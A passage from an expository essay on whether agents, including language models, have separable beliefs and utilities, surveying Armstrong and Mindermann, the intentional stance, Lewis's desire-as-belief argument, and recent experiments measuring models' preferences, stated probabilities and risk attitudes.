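The top row is the sort of description most people would give. The other four describe her as perfectly rational, perfectly anti-rational, indifferent to reward, or wanting to get soaked but repeatedly failing. All five predict exactly the same behaviour, so watching her for longer would not help us choose between them.

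This problem differs from the one with expected-utility maximisers, whose choice rule we knew. A mistake here could also lead to a large loss. If the machine acts for her without knowing her reward function, then whatever it does, there is some reward function for which its loss is at least half the largest possible.

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by taking the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Suppose the shortest program for the walker's policy is a million characters long. For any pair that fits her behaviour, running the planner on the reward function produces this policy, so the program for such a pair can't be much shorter than a million characters. But once we have the policy, a few more instructions are enough to construct the perfectly rational,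 anti-rational and indifferent pairs, so all three are almost as simple as a pair that fits her behaviour can be.

The reasonable pair probably needs a longer program because it must also specify how strong each of her biases is. For example, people who have just thought about the last digits of their social security number will pay more for goods if the digits are high. To describe this bias fully, we would have to say how much it affects each person and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Simplicity also cannot separate the reasonable pair from the one that reverses it, which only adds two minus signs.

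This argument depends on the programming language, because the reasonable pair could be a single character long in a language designed for the purpose. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that a reasonable language can express their basic constructions briefly, which seems fair. They do not prove that the reasonable pair is more complex, but they offer some evidence that judgements about rationality contain information that behaviour does not. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, and people disagree about which of the Allais choices are rational and sometimes change their minds after hearing an argument.

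Other measures of simplicity do not solve the problem. Counting a program's running time still allows the indifferent pair, and also the other two if the planner can inspect the program that computes the reward. Limiting only the planner's complexity allows the perfectly rational pair, whose planner is trivial, and limiting only the reward's complexity allows the indifferent pair. Requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complex also fails, because we could use one trivial pair in half of all situations and another in the rest.

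To choose the right pair, we need what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. A common one is that people choose better acts more often than worse ones and make mistakes at random. This rules out the anti-rational planner, but it makes systematic mistakes look like preferences, so someone who repeatedly gives in to temptation would seem to want what she gives in to. Researchers have also specified particular biases, such as putting too much weight on the near future, and inferred them together with the person's preferences. Another approach starts with a nearly rational planner and adjusts it to fit the person's behaviour.

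Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share such assumptions, because people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational. We use these assumptions, for instance, to tell informative advertising from manipulation. If a person buys something after seeing an advertisement, her purchase fits both the description that she wanted it and the description that the advertisement led her to act against what she wanted.

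Evidence about how the agent works might also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob is playing so confidently that he may have the one hand that beats it. She stays in. She may want the money and be estimating her chances from the cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and be judging his hand from his confidence. If we could read the algorithm she follows, we might see which quantity she calculates and whether a high or low value makes her stay in. We would still have to know what the symbols stand for, which is much harder for a brain than for a program with labelled variables. But the example shows that two agents can behave alike in a given situation and still differ in what they believe and want.

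### Treating a system as if it had a goal

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that we can often predict a system by treating it as an agent with beliefs and goals, an approach he called the intentional stance. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) give a mathematical version of the idea in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, with the proofs in *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025). They ask which beliefs and goals an observer could consistently attribute to a system, not whether the system is really an agent.

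Like Armstrong and Mindermann, they assume that the observer knows the system's whole policy, including how it would respond to inputs it never receives. Time moves in steps, and the system has finitely many possible inputs and outputs. The observer then describes an environment that the system supposedly believes it is in, together with an event that counts as success. The system need not be able to tell whether it has succeeded. The description is permissible if no other policy would give a higher probability of succeeding at least once in that environment.

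Every system has at least one permissible description, because we can always say that it has a goal it cannot affect. If the system never acts at random, its policy is even the only best one under some description. For example, we might say that a thermostat believes it can no longer succeed if it ever fails to turn on the heating below 19 degrees. No such description exists for a system that acts at random, because it could do equally well by always taking one of the acts it chooses between. We therefore can't tell agents from other systems just by checking whether their behaviour is the best way to reach some goal.

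McGregor and colleagues combine the belief and the goal in a single object, and note that the two are hard to separate. Suppose a robot has a 90 per cent chance of success on its first step. If it succeeds, it enters a room where the left-hand button brings another success. If it fails, it enters an identical-looking room where the right-hand button brings success. The robot only needs to succeed once, so it should press the right-hand button, which guarantees at least one success. Pressing the left-hand button would leave the probability at 90 per cent.

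At this point we can describe the robot as certain that it is in the room where the right-hand button works, and as wanting to succeed. We can also describe it as giving this room a probability of only 10 per cent, but not caring about a second success. The change in the goal makes up for the change in the belief. To reach the belief in the first description, the robot would have to update as though it had learned that it failed, although it has not learned this. McGregor and colleagues call this value-laden filtering, and prove that a description updated in this way always remains permissible when nothing limits the system's abilities. The description may not remain permissible if the system has limited memory.

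This account sets out what we may attribute to a system, but not what we should. McGregor and colleagues doubt that it would ever be useful to explain a real agent's behaviour by saying that it believes it must do exactly what it does. They suspect that limits on memory and reasoning might help to identify better descriptions, but their theory does not yet rank descriptions. It also cannot distinguish someone who believes that a jar contains seven biscuits from someone who believes that the square of the number of biscuits is 49.

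### What learning changes

In 2009 Wei Dai, a programmer who writes about decision theory, asked in a forum post why we divide preferences into beliefs and values at all. One defence raised in the discussion was that the two have different functions, since learning should change an agent's beliefs but not its utilities.

A forecast that is twice as likely before rain as before dry weather doubles the weight of what happens to the walker in the rain, relative to what happens to her in dry weather. We can describe this as a rise in her probability of rain from 0.3 to about 0.46, or as a doubling of all her utilities in the rain. On the second description, she changes what she values every time she hears a forecast.

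Storing probabilities and utilities separately can also save memory. An agent that considers 1,000 states and 100 outcomes could store 100,000 products of a probability and a utility, one for each combination. If the value of an outcome does not depend on the state, the agent could store 1,000 probabilities and 100 utilities instead. A new forecast would then change only the probabilities, and the agent could use those probabilities for any decision, including decisions about goals it acquires later.

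This is a good reason to build an agent with separate beliefs and utilities, and perhaps to expect evolution or training to produce one. It doesn't show that any particular agent has them, or settle what the walker believes. If her probability of rain was 0.6, with the matching utilities, the same forecast raises it to 0.75 and again leaves her utilities unchanged. The robot with the two buttons complicates this further, because one description of it requires its beliefs to change in a way that depends on its goal.

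### Could a desire be a kind of belief?

Even if utilities stay fixed, learning can change what the walker wants. After the forecast, she wants the umbrella more because she thinks she is more likely to need it. Some philosophers go further and suggest that to want something is just to believe that it would be good. If so, evidence that changes our beliefs could change all our desires too, and utility would not be a separate part of the agent.

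David Lewis argued in 1988 that this view conflicts with decision theory, and gave a simpler proof in 1996. Let *A* be "the walker visits her mother" and *G* be "it would be good for her to visit". In its simplest form, the view is that *V*(*A*) = *P*(*G*), where *V* is Jeffrey's desirability and things are either good (1) or not (0). The equation must still hold whatever she learns.

Suppose *A* and *G* each have probability 1/2 and are independent, so *V*(*A*) is also 1/2. She then learns that at least one of them is true. This rules out only worlds in which she does not visit, and *V*(*A*) is an average over the worlds in which she does, so it is still 1/2. But the probability of *G* has risen from 1/2 to (1/2)/(3/4) = 2/3. Her desire to visit and her belief that visiting would be good were equal, and now they are not. The same thing happens whenever she thinks *G* is possible and gives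 some chance to *A* and *G* both being false.

This argument uses Jeffrey's averaging rule and assumes that she learns by conditionalisation, meaning that her new probabilities are her old ones given what she has learned. It also assumes, in line with the functional defence, that learning leaves the values of possible worlds fixed.

Huw Price and John Broome replied that we should compare her desire with what she believes supposing that she visits. The equation becomes *V*(*A*) = *P*(*G* | *A*). In the example, both sides equal 1/2 before and after she learns that *A* or *G* is true, so the conflict disappears. Broome's version also replaces the two values with degrees of goodness, so her desire to visit matches how good she expects things to be if she does.

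Lewis accepted that the revised equation is consistent, but denied that it gives his opponents what they want. If *A* describes a whole possible world, supposing that *A* is true settles whether *G* is true. *V*(*A*) is then 1 or 0 whatever the agent believes, so everyone who satisfies the equation values each possible world the same. The view would then be that every rational agent must have certain ultimate desires.

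In 2016, Richard Bradley and H. Orri Stefánsson objected to a different step, Lewis's assumption that becoming certain of *A* does not change how desirable *A* is. As we saw with the student who had decided to study, this is false if we always set the desirability of *T*, which is true in every world, to 0. But they also proved that the view fails even without this assumption if there are only two levels of goodness. With more levels, a version of the view is consistent with decision theory, provided that the content of claims such as "visiting is good" is not fixed. Two people with the same evidence could then still want different things, because the worlds in which "visiting is good" is true would differ between them.

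## Do language models have separable beliefs and utilities?

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. We can ask one for a choice or a probability thousands of times, each time in a fresh conversation with no trace of the earlier questions. We can't do this with people, because asking Mr Smith about his wife's chances might change the bets he then accepts. Most experiments on language models measure only one part of an expected-utility maximiser and either fix the others or leave them out.

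### Ranking outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for utilities in language models. They compiled a list of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed each of 23 models two outcomes at a time, asked which implied state of the world it would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeated each question several times, with the options in both orders, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome. The list contains 124,750 pairs, so they used an algorithm to pick the most informative ones.

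To turn these frequencies into utilities, they used a Thurstonian model. It treats the utility of each outcome as a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each comparison takes a fresh draw from both curves, and the higher draw wins. The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is then:

*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. If both curves have a standard deviation of 1, the model should choose the better outcome 76 per cent of the time when their means are 1 and 0, and 98 per cent of the time when they are 3 and 0. A computer finds the means and standard deviations that best match the recorded frequencies. A close match shows that one ranking summarises the choices well.

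In the largest models, preferences were cyclic in fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples of outcomes. Larger models also answered more decisively, which Mazeika and colleagues interpret as a sign of completeness. This is weak evidence, because a traveller with no preference between Austin and Boston would still have to answer "A" or "B", and an agent that is indifferent between many outcomes can still have complete preferences.

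These utilities differ from von Neumann and Morgenstern's. The gaps between them reflect how reliably the model chooses one outcome over another, which can differ from how much more it values that outcome. Most people would choose $11 over $10 every time, though the difference hardly matters to them. The utilities also depend partly on beliefs, as Jeffrey's desirabilities do, because the model has to infer what each observation implies about the world.

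Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, reports that Mazeika and colleagues found large models broadly consistent with expected utility, but that later stress tests found substantial incoherence. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that results of such choice tests vary with the prompt, the model, its version and the subject. It recommends using the tests to diagnose a trained system, not as evidence that the system has a stable utility function.

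### Offering preferred outcomes as rewards

If a model's ranking works like a utility function, it should also affect what the model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this on seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. They first fitted rankings in four domains. Three concerned saving the lives of people of different religions, people of different nationalities, or animals of different species, and the fourth concerned government policies. The rankings predicted choices left out of the fitting with a mean accuracy of 94.4 per cent and a minimum of 88.9 per cent.

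Zhou and Ackerman then had the models write essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. For each comparison, the model wrote one entry for an outcome in the top third of its own ranking and another for an outcome in the bottom third. Three language models judged which entry was better without knowing which outcome each was written for.

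In 8,400 comparisons, the entries written for preferred outcomes won 51.2 per cent of the time, excluding ties, which is indistinguishable from chance (95 per cent confidence interval 48.7 to 53.6). None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. Offering preferred outcomes also did not produce better writing than offering no outcome.

Other changes to the prompt did affect the writing.

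| Difference between the two prompts | Wins for the first prompt |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome, or less preferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Instruction to try hard, or no such instruction | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer, or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause, or no sponsor | 40.5% |

The models could therefore write better or worse, and the judges could tell the difference. The test of effort also suggests that the models did not do their best for every outcome, even though a low-ranked one could involve saving lives. Both of the test's prompts promised money for a children's hospital, yet the models wrote better when told to try hard.

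Zhou and Ackerman conclude that a coherent ranking is not evidence that a model's preferences will influence its behaviour elsewhere. Their experiment does not show which part of the explanation fails. For an expected-utility maximiser, the benefit of trying harder is:

(*p*₁ − *p*₀) × (*U*(outcome) − *U*(no outcome))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₀ are the model's probabilities of bringing about the outcome with and without the extra effort. The benefit could be zero because the outcome has no value for the model or because the model gives no credence to the sponsor's promise. Or the model may not compare expected utilities at all when it writes. The result for harmful causes shows that what a sponsor would fund can affect the quality of a model's writing. But Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, and such training could lower the quality without any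 calculation of utility.

### Stated probabilities and decisions

One way to study beliefs is to choose a task where the utilities seem obvious. *Who is More Bayesian* (Mu, Rawat and colleagues, 2025) uses an experiment in which someone secretly rolls a die to choose between two cages of coloured balls, then draws several balls from the chosen cage. The subject has to say which cage the balls came from.

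Suppose cage A is used if the die shows 1 or 2, and cage B otherwise. Two-thirds of the balls in cage A are red, compared with half of those in cage B. Drawing four red balls out of six is 1.4 times as likely with cage A. But cage B was twice as likely to begin with, so the probability of cage A is only 0.41 and the subject should answer B. Mu and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 often ignored the starting probabilities and did worse than people. GPT-4 did about as well as people, GPT-4o did slightly better, and o1 answered almost perfectly. The method assumes that the model values only a correct answer, and each answer shows only whether the model's probability for cage A is above or below 1/2.

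Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, make no assumption about what the model values. They show a model some evidence *x* about a patient and ask for the probability of a disease. In a separate conversation, they show it the same evidence and ask it to choose an act *a*: diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer. If θ is whether the patient has the disease and *P*ₑ(θ | *x*) is the stated probability, their condition is:

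*a* ⊥ θ | *P*ₑ(θ | *x*)

The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of". In words, once we know the probability the model stated, learning which act it chose should not help us predict whether the patient has the disease.

Suppose a model states a probability of 30 per cent for each of 100 patients, 30 of whom have the disease. It diagnoses the disease in 40 of them and rules it out in 60. If the condition holds, we should expect about 12 of the 40 and 18 of the 60 to have the disease. If instead 20 of the 40 and 10 of the 60 have it, the model's decisions reflect information that its stated probabilities leave out. The condition does not require the probabilities to be accurate. The model could still pass if 50 of the 100 patients had the disease, as long as the proportion was the same in both groups.

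An expected-utility maximiser satisfies the condition if it states its true beliefs, because the evidence affects its choice only through its belief about the disease. So does an agent that chooses partly at random, provided the randomness has nothing to do with the disease. Yamin and colleagues therefore allow any agent that picks a probability *q*ₐ for each act so as to maximise:

Σ *q*ₐ × EU(*a*) − *C*(*q*)

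*C* is a strictly convex function of the agent's choice probabilities. For example, it might penalise departures from a default policy. If a model fails the condition, no agent of this kind, whatever its *U* and *C*, could hold the stated beliefs and act as the model does. The one restriction is that utility may depend on the act and the disease but not directly on the evidence. Without this restriction, any behaviour would fit some utility function, as in Shah's argument.

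A model that both answered and acted at random would also satisfy the condition. Yamin and colleagues therefore also require that, as the stated probability rises, the model's choices shift towards acts that are worth relatively more if the patient has the disease. They prove that a model meets both conditions exactly when some agent of roughly this kind could hold the stated beliefs and make the same choices.

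The study tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four tasks (heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in children), with 200 cases for each. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the independence condition. The study measured the size of the failures by comparing predictions of the disease from the model's stated probability alone with predictions that also used its act. Adding the act reduced the average squared error by about 5 per cent for DeepSeek and for GPT-5 with high reasoning, 6 per cent for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and 15 per cent for Llama. The models did better on the second condition, with only one clear failure, by Llama on fever.

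The stated probabilities are useful but incomplete summaries of what the models act on. This can happen without a model hiding anything, for example if it rounds 27 and 33 per cent to 30 when asked but acts on the exact figures.

Passing the test would not show that the stated probabilities are right. When there are only two states, a model that passes with a stated probability *p* would also pass if it reported *p*² instead, because squaring keeps different probabilities different and in the same order. The test allows utilities to depend on the state, so passing would not show whether the model acts on a probability of 0.6 or 0.36.

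Yamin and colleagues also checked whether the models' stated probabilities depend on the payoff, which they should not if beliefs are separate from utilities. They told the models that a squared-error penalty would apply, then asked for the probabilities again. GPT-5's and DeepSeek's answers changed about as much as they did when the same question was repeated, but Llama's changed considerably more.

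### Testing both together

Andrews proposes tests based on representation theorems. The tests use three results that apply to a finite set of answers, rather than Savage's theorem, which requires preferences among every possible act. Andrews turns each result into a score that is zero when the answers are coherent.

The first is de Finetti's theorem about Dutch books. The score is the largest profit a bookmaker can guarantee per dollar staked. For example, the walker who was certain to lose 20 cents on two $1 bets would score 0.1.

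The second, Afriat's theorem, concerns preferences. A model repeatedly divides a budget among several goods, at different prices each time. If it buys one bundle when it could have afforded another, it reveals a preference for the first. Some utility function fits its purchases if and only if these preferences never form a cycle in which a rejected bundle was strictly cheaper than the one bought instead. Andrews reports that GPT-3.5 came very close to passing in a 2023 study, which used only two goods at a time.

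The third result, by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito, tests beliefs and utilities together. The model now spends its budget on claims that each pay $1 in one state. Suppose it makes these purchases:

| | Price of a rain claim | Price of a dry claim | Rain claims bought | Dry claims bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Round 2 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 6 |

In round 1, the model buys more rain claims than dry claims, even though rain claims cost twice as much. If each extra dollar adds no more utility than the one before, this maximises expected utility only if the model assigns rain at least twice the probability of dry weather. In round 2, the prices are equal and it buys more dry claims, so it would have to assign rain no more probability than dry weather, which is inconsistent with round 1.

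Echenique and Saito's axiom, the Strong Axiom of Revealed Subjective Expected Utility, generalises this reasoning. We list pairs of purchases, with the larger quantity first in each pair. Each state and each round must appear as often among the first purchases as among the second. We then divide the first price in each pair by the second and multiply the results. The axiom requires that this product never exceed 1.

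We can pair the 4 rain claims with the 2 dry claims in round 1, and the 6 dry claims with the 5 rain claims in round 2. The list is balanced, and the product is 2/1 × 1/1 = 2, so the purchases violate the axiom.

The same purchases pass Afriat's test. The model could have afforded its first bundle in round 2, but its second bundle would have cost 16 in round 1, when it had 10 to spend. So a utility function for pairs of quantities fits the purchases, but no combination of a belief and a single concave utility function for money does.

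Andrews scores the violation by shrinking the first quantity in each pair until no violation remains. Multiplying 6 by 5/6 reduces it to 5, which removes the violation, so the score is 1 − 5/6, or about 0.17.

According to Andrews, nobody appears to have run this third test on language models. The test covers only payoffs in money, and an agent whose utility function is not concave can fail it while maximising expected utility. Echenique and Saito also have a version that allows utilities to depend on the state. The purchases in the table would pass that version, but we could then no longer infer the model's beliefs from them.

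Andrews suggests giving the model a fixed role, such as a weather forecaster, for each set of questions, because answers given in different roles may not agree. This makes the tests fairer, but passing them shows only that the model is coherent within that role. Andrews also stresses that a perfectly coherent model could have terrible beliefs and goals.

### How a model picks one token

In these experiments, researchers must usually guess how a model turns its evaluations into a choice. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, avoid this by allowing only a single token, the unit in which language models produce text. Before producing a token, a model gives every possible token a score, called a logit. The standard rule for choosing token *i* is:

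*P*(*i*) = exp(*u*ᵢ/τ) / Σ exp(*u*ⱼ/τ)

Here *u*ᵢ is the token's score, τ is a setting called temperature, and the sum covers all tokens. If "A" scores 1 point more than "B" and every other token has a negligible chance, the model picks "A" 73 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88 per cent at 0.5. Economists use the same formula, the logit rule, to model people who choose the option with the highest utility after random noise is added to each option's utility.

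The formula holds whatever the scores are, so we can't conclude from it that the scores measure utility. A model that always gave "A" the highest score would fit it too. Armstrong and Mindermann also showed, with planners and rewards, that the same behaviour can be divided in other ways. Buchanan and Foster therefore test whether the scores depend on what the options are or on how the menu presents them.

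Twelve models chose between investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and standard deviation. After correction for the order of the options, every model favoured portfolios with higher returns and less risk, and their preferences rarely formed cycles. The models did much worse on two tests of whether irrelevant features affected their choices. In one, "A" and "B" were the same portfolio. In the other, the menu gained a third portfolio that was worse than both others. On these tests, a score of 1 means the feature had no effect.

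| Model | Identical options | Worse third option added |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.836 | 0.920 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.000 | 0.802 |
| GPT-4o | 0.009 | 0.301 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.000 | 0.122 |

Nine of the twelve models scored below 0.1 on identical options, so one label received over 95 per cent of the choices on average. On the other test, a score of 0.122 means that the odds between the original two portfolios changed by a factor of about 15, which would turn an even chance into 94 to 6. Buchanan and Foster say that the two failures tend to occur together, but the correlation across their twelve models is only about 0.24.

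These shifts seldom change which portfolio a model prefers unless the two are nearly equal in value, but they do change how strongly it appears to prefer one. This can distort Thurstonian utilities, because the gaps between them are estimated from how often the model chooses each option. Asking each question in both orders cancels a bias towards one label, but it also makes a model that always answers "A" indistinguishable from one that is indifferent.

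Buchanan and Foster also estimated each model's aversion to risk, using the utility function

*V* = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where μ is now the expected return and σ the standard deviation, both in per cent. The estimates of β were positive for every model, from about 0.003 for the Qwen 3 models to 0.011 for Ministral 3. Compare a portfolio with a return of 5 and a standard deviation of 10 with one that has a return of 12 and a standard deviation of 35. With β = 0.003, the riskier portfolio is better, at 7.9 against 4.6. With β = 0.011, it is worse, at −3.1 against 3.6. The prompt supplies the risks, so this measures utility in roughly the way von Neumann and Morgenstern did.

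Finally, they trained Llama 3.1 (8B) towards β values of 0.0001 and 0.0045, and measured 0.000087 and 0.00456 on new menus. By their own standard errors, both targets fall slightly outside the 95 per cent confidence intervals, although they write that both lie within them. The training also raised the score for identical options from 0.836 to about 0.99, so it changed more than the model's attitude to risk. All these results concern answers that a model gives immediately, and it might choose differently after reasoning at length.

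### Supplying the parts separately

We could also build a system from parts that are separate from the start, rather than look for separate parts inside a model. The LessWrong post *Decomposing Agency: Capabilities without Desires* (owencb, 2024) divides an agent into goals, situational awareness, planning capacity and implementation capacity. For example, someone making tea wants tea, knows where the kettle is, can plan to go downstairs and put it on, and has the hands and legs to do so. These four parts correspond loosely to utilities, beliefs, the choice rule and the available acts.

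People already divide these parts among themselves. A doctor supplies a diagnosis and a plan, and the patient supplies the goal and carries out the treatment at home. The executor of a will supplies everything except the goal. Similarly, one AI system could assess a situation, a second could plan, and a third could act, all working from a goal a person has written down. The planning system would then need no goals of its own.

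The post acknowledges that it may be hard to build a strong planner without it acquiring some goal of its own, which could distort its plans. Passing information between the parts also adds overhead. One reader added that the parts depend on each other, since what is worth knowing depends on the goal, and a good planner will often plan to gather more information. Parts that developed together may therefore work better than parts from different sources. About a year later, one of the post's authors wrote that it raised many more questions than it answered, and that they had made little further progress on them.

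Even with such a system, we would have to check that the planner uses the beliefs and the goal it receives. Yamin and colleagues' test could help us check the beliefs. If the planner's acts predicted the state better than the probabilities supplied to it, the planner would be using information from somewhere else. Checking the goal is harder, because a planner with a slightly different goal might choose the same acts in every case we tried.
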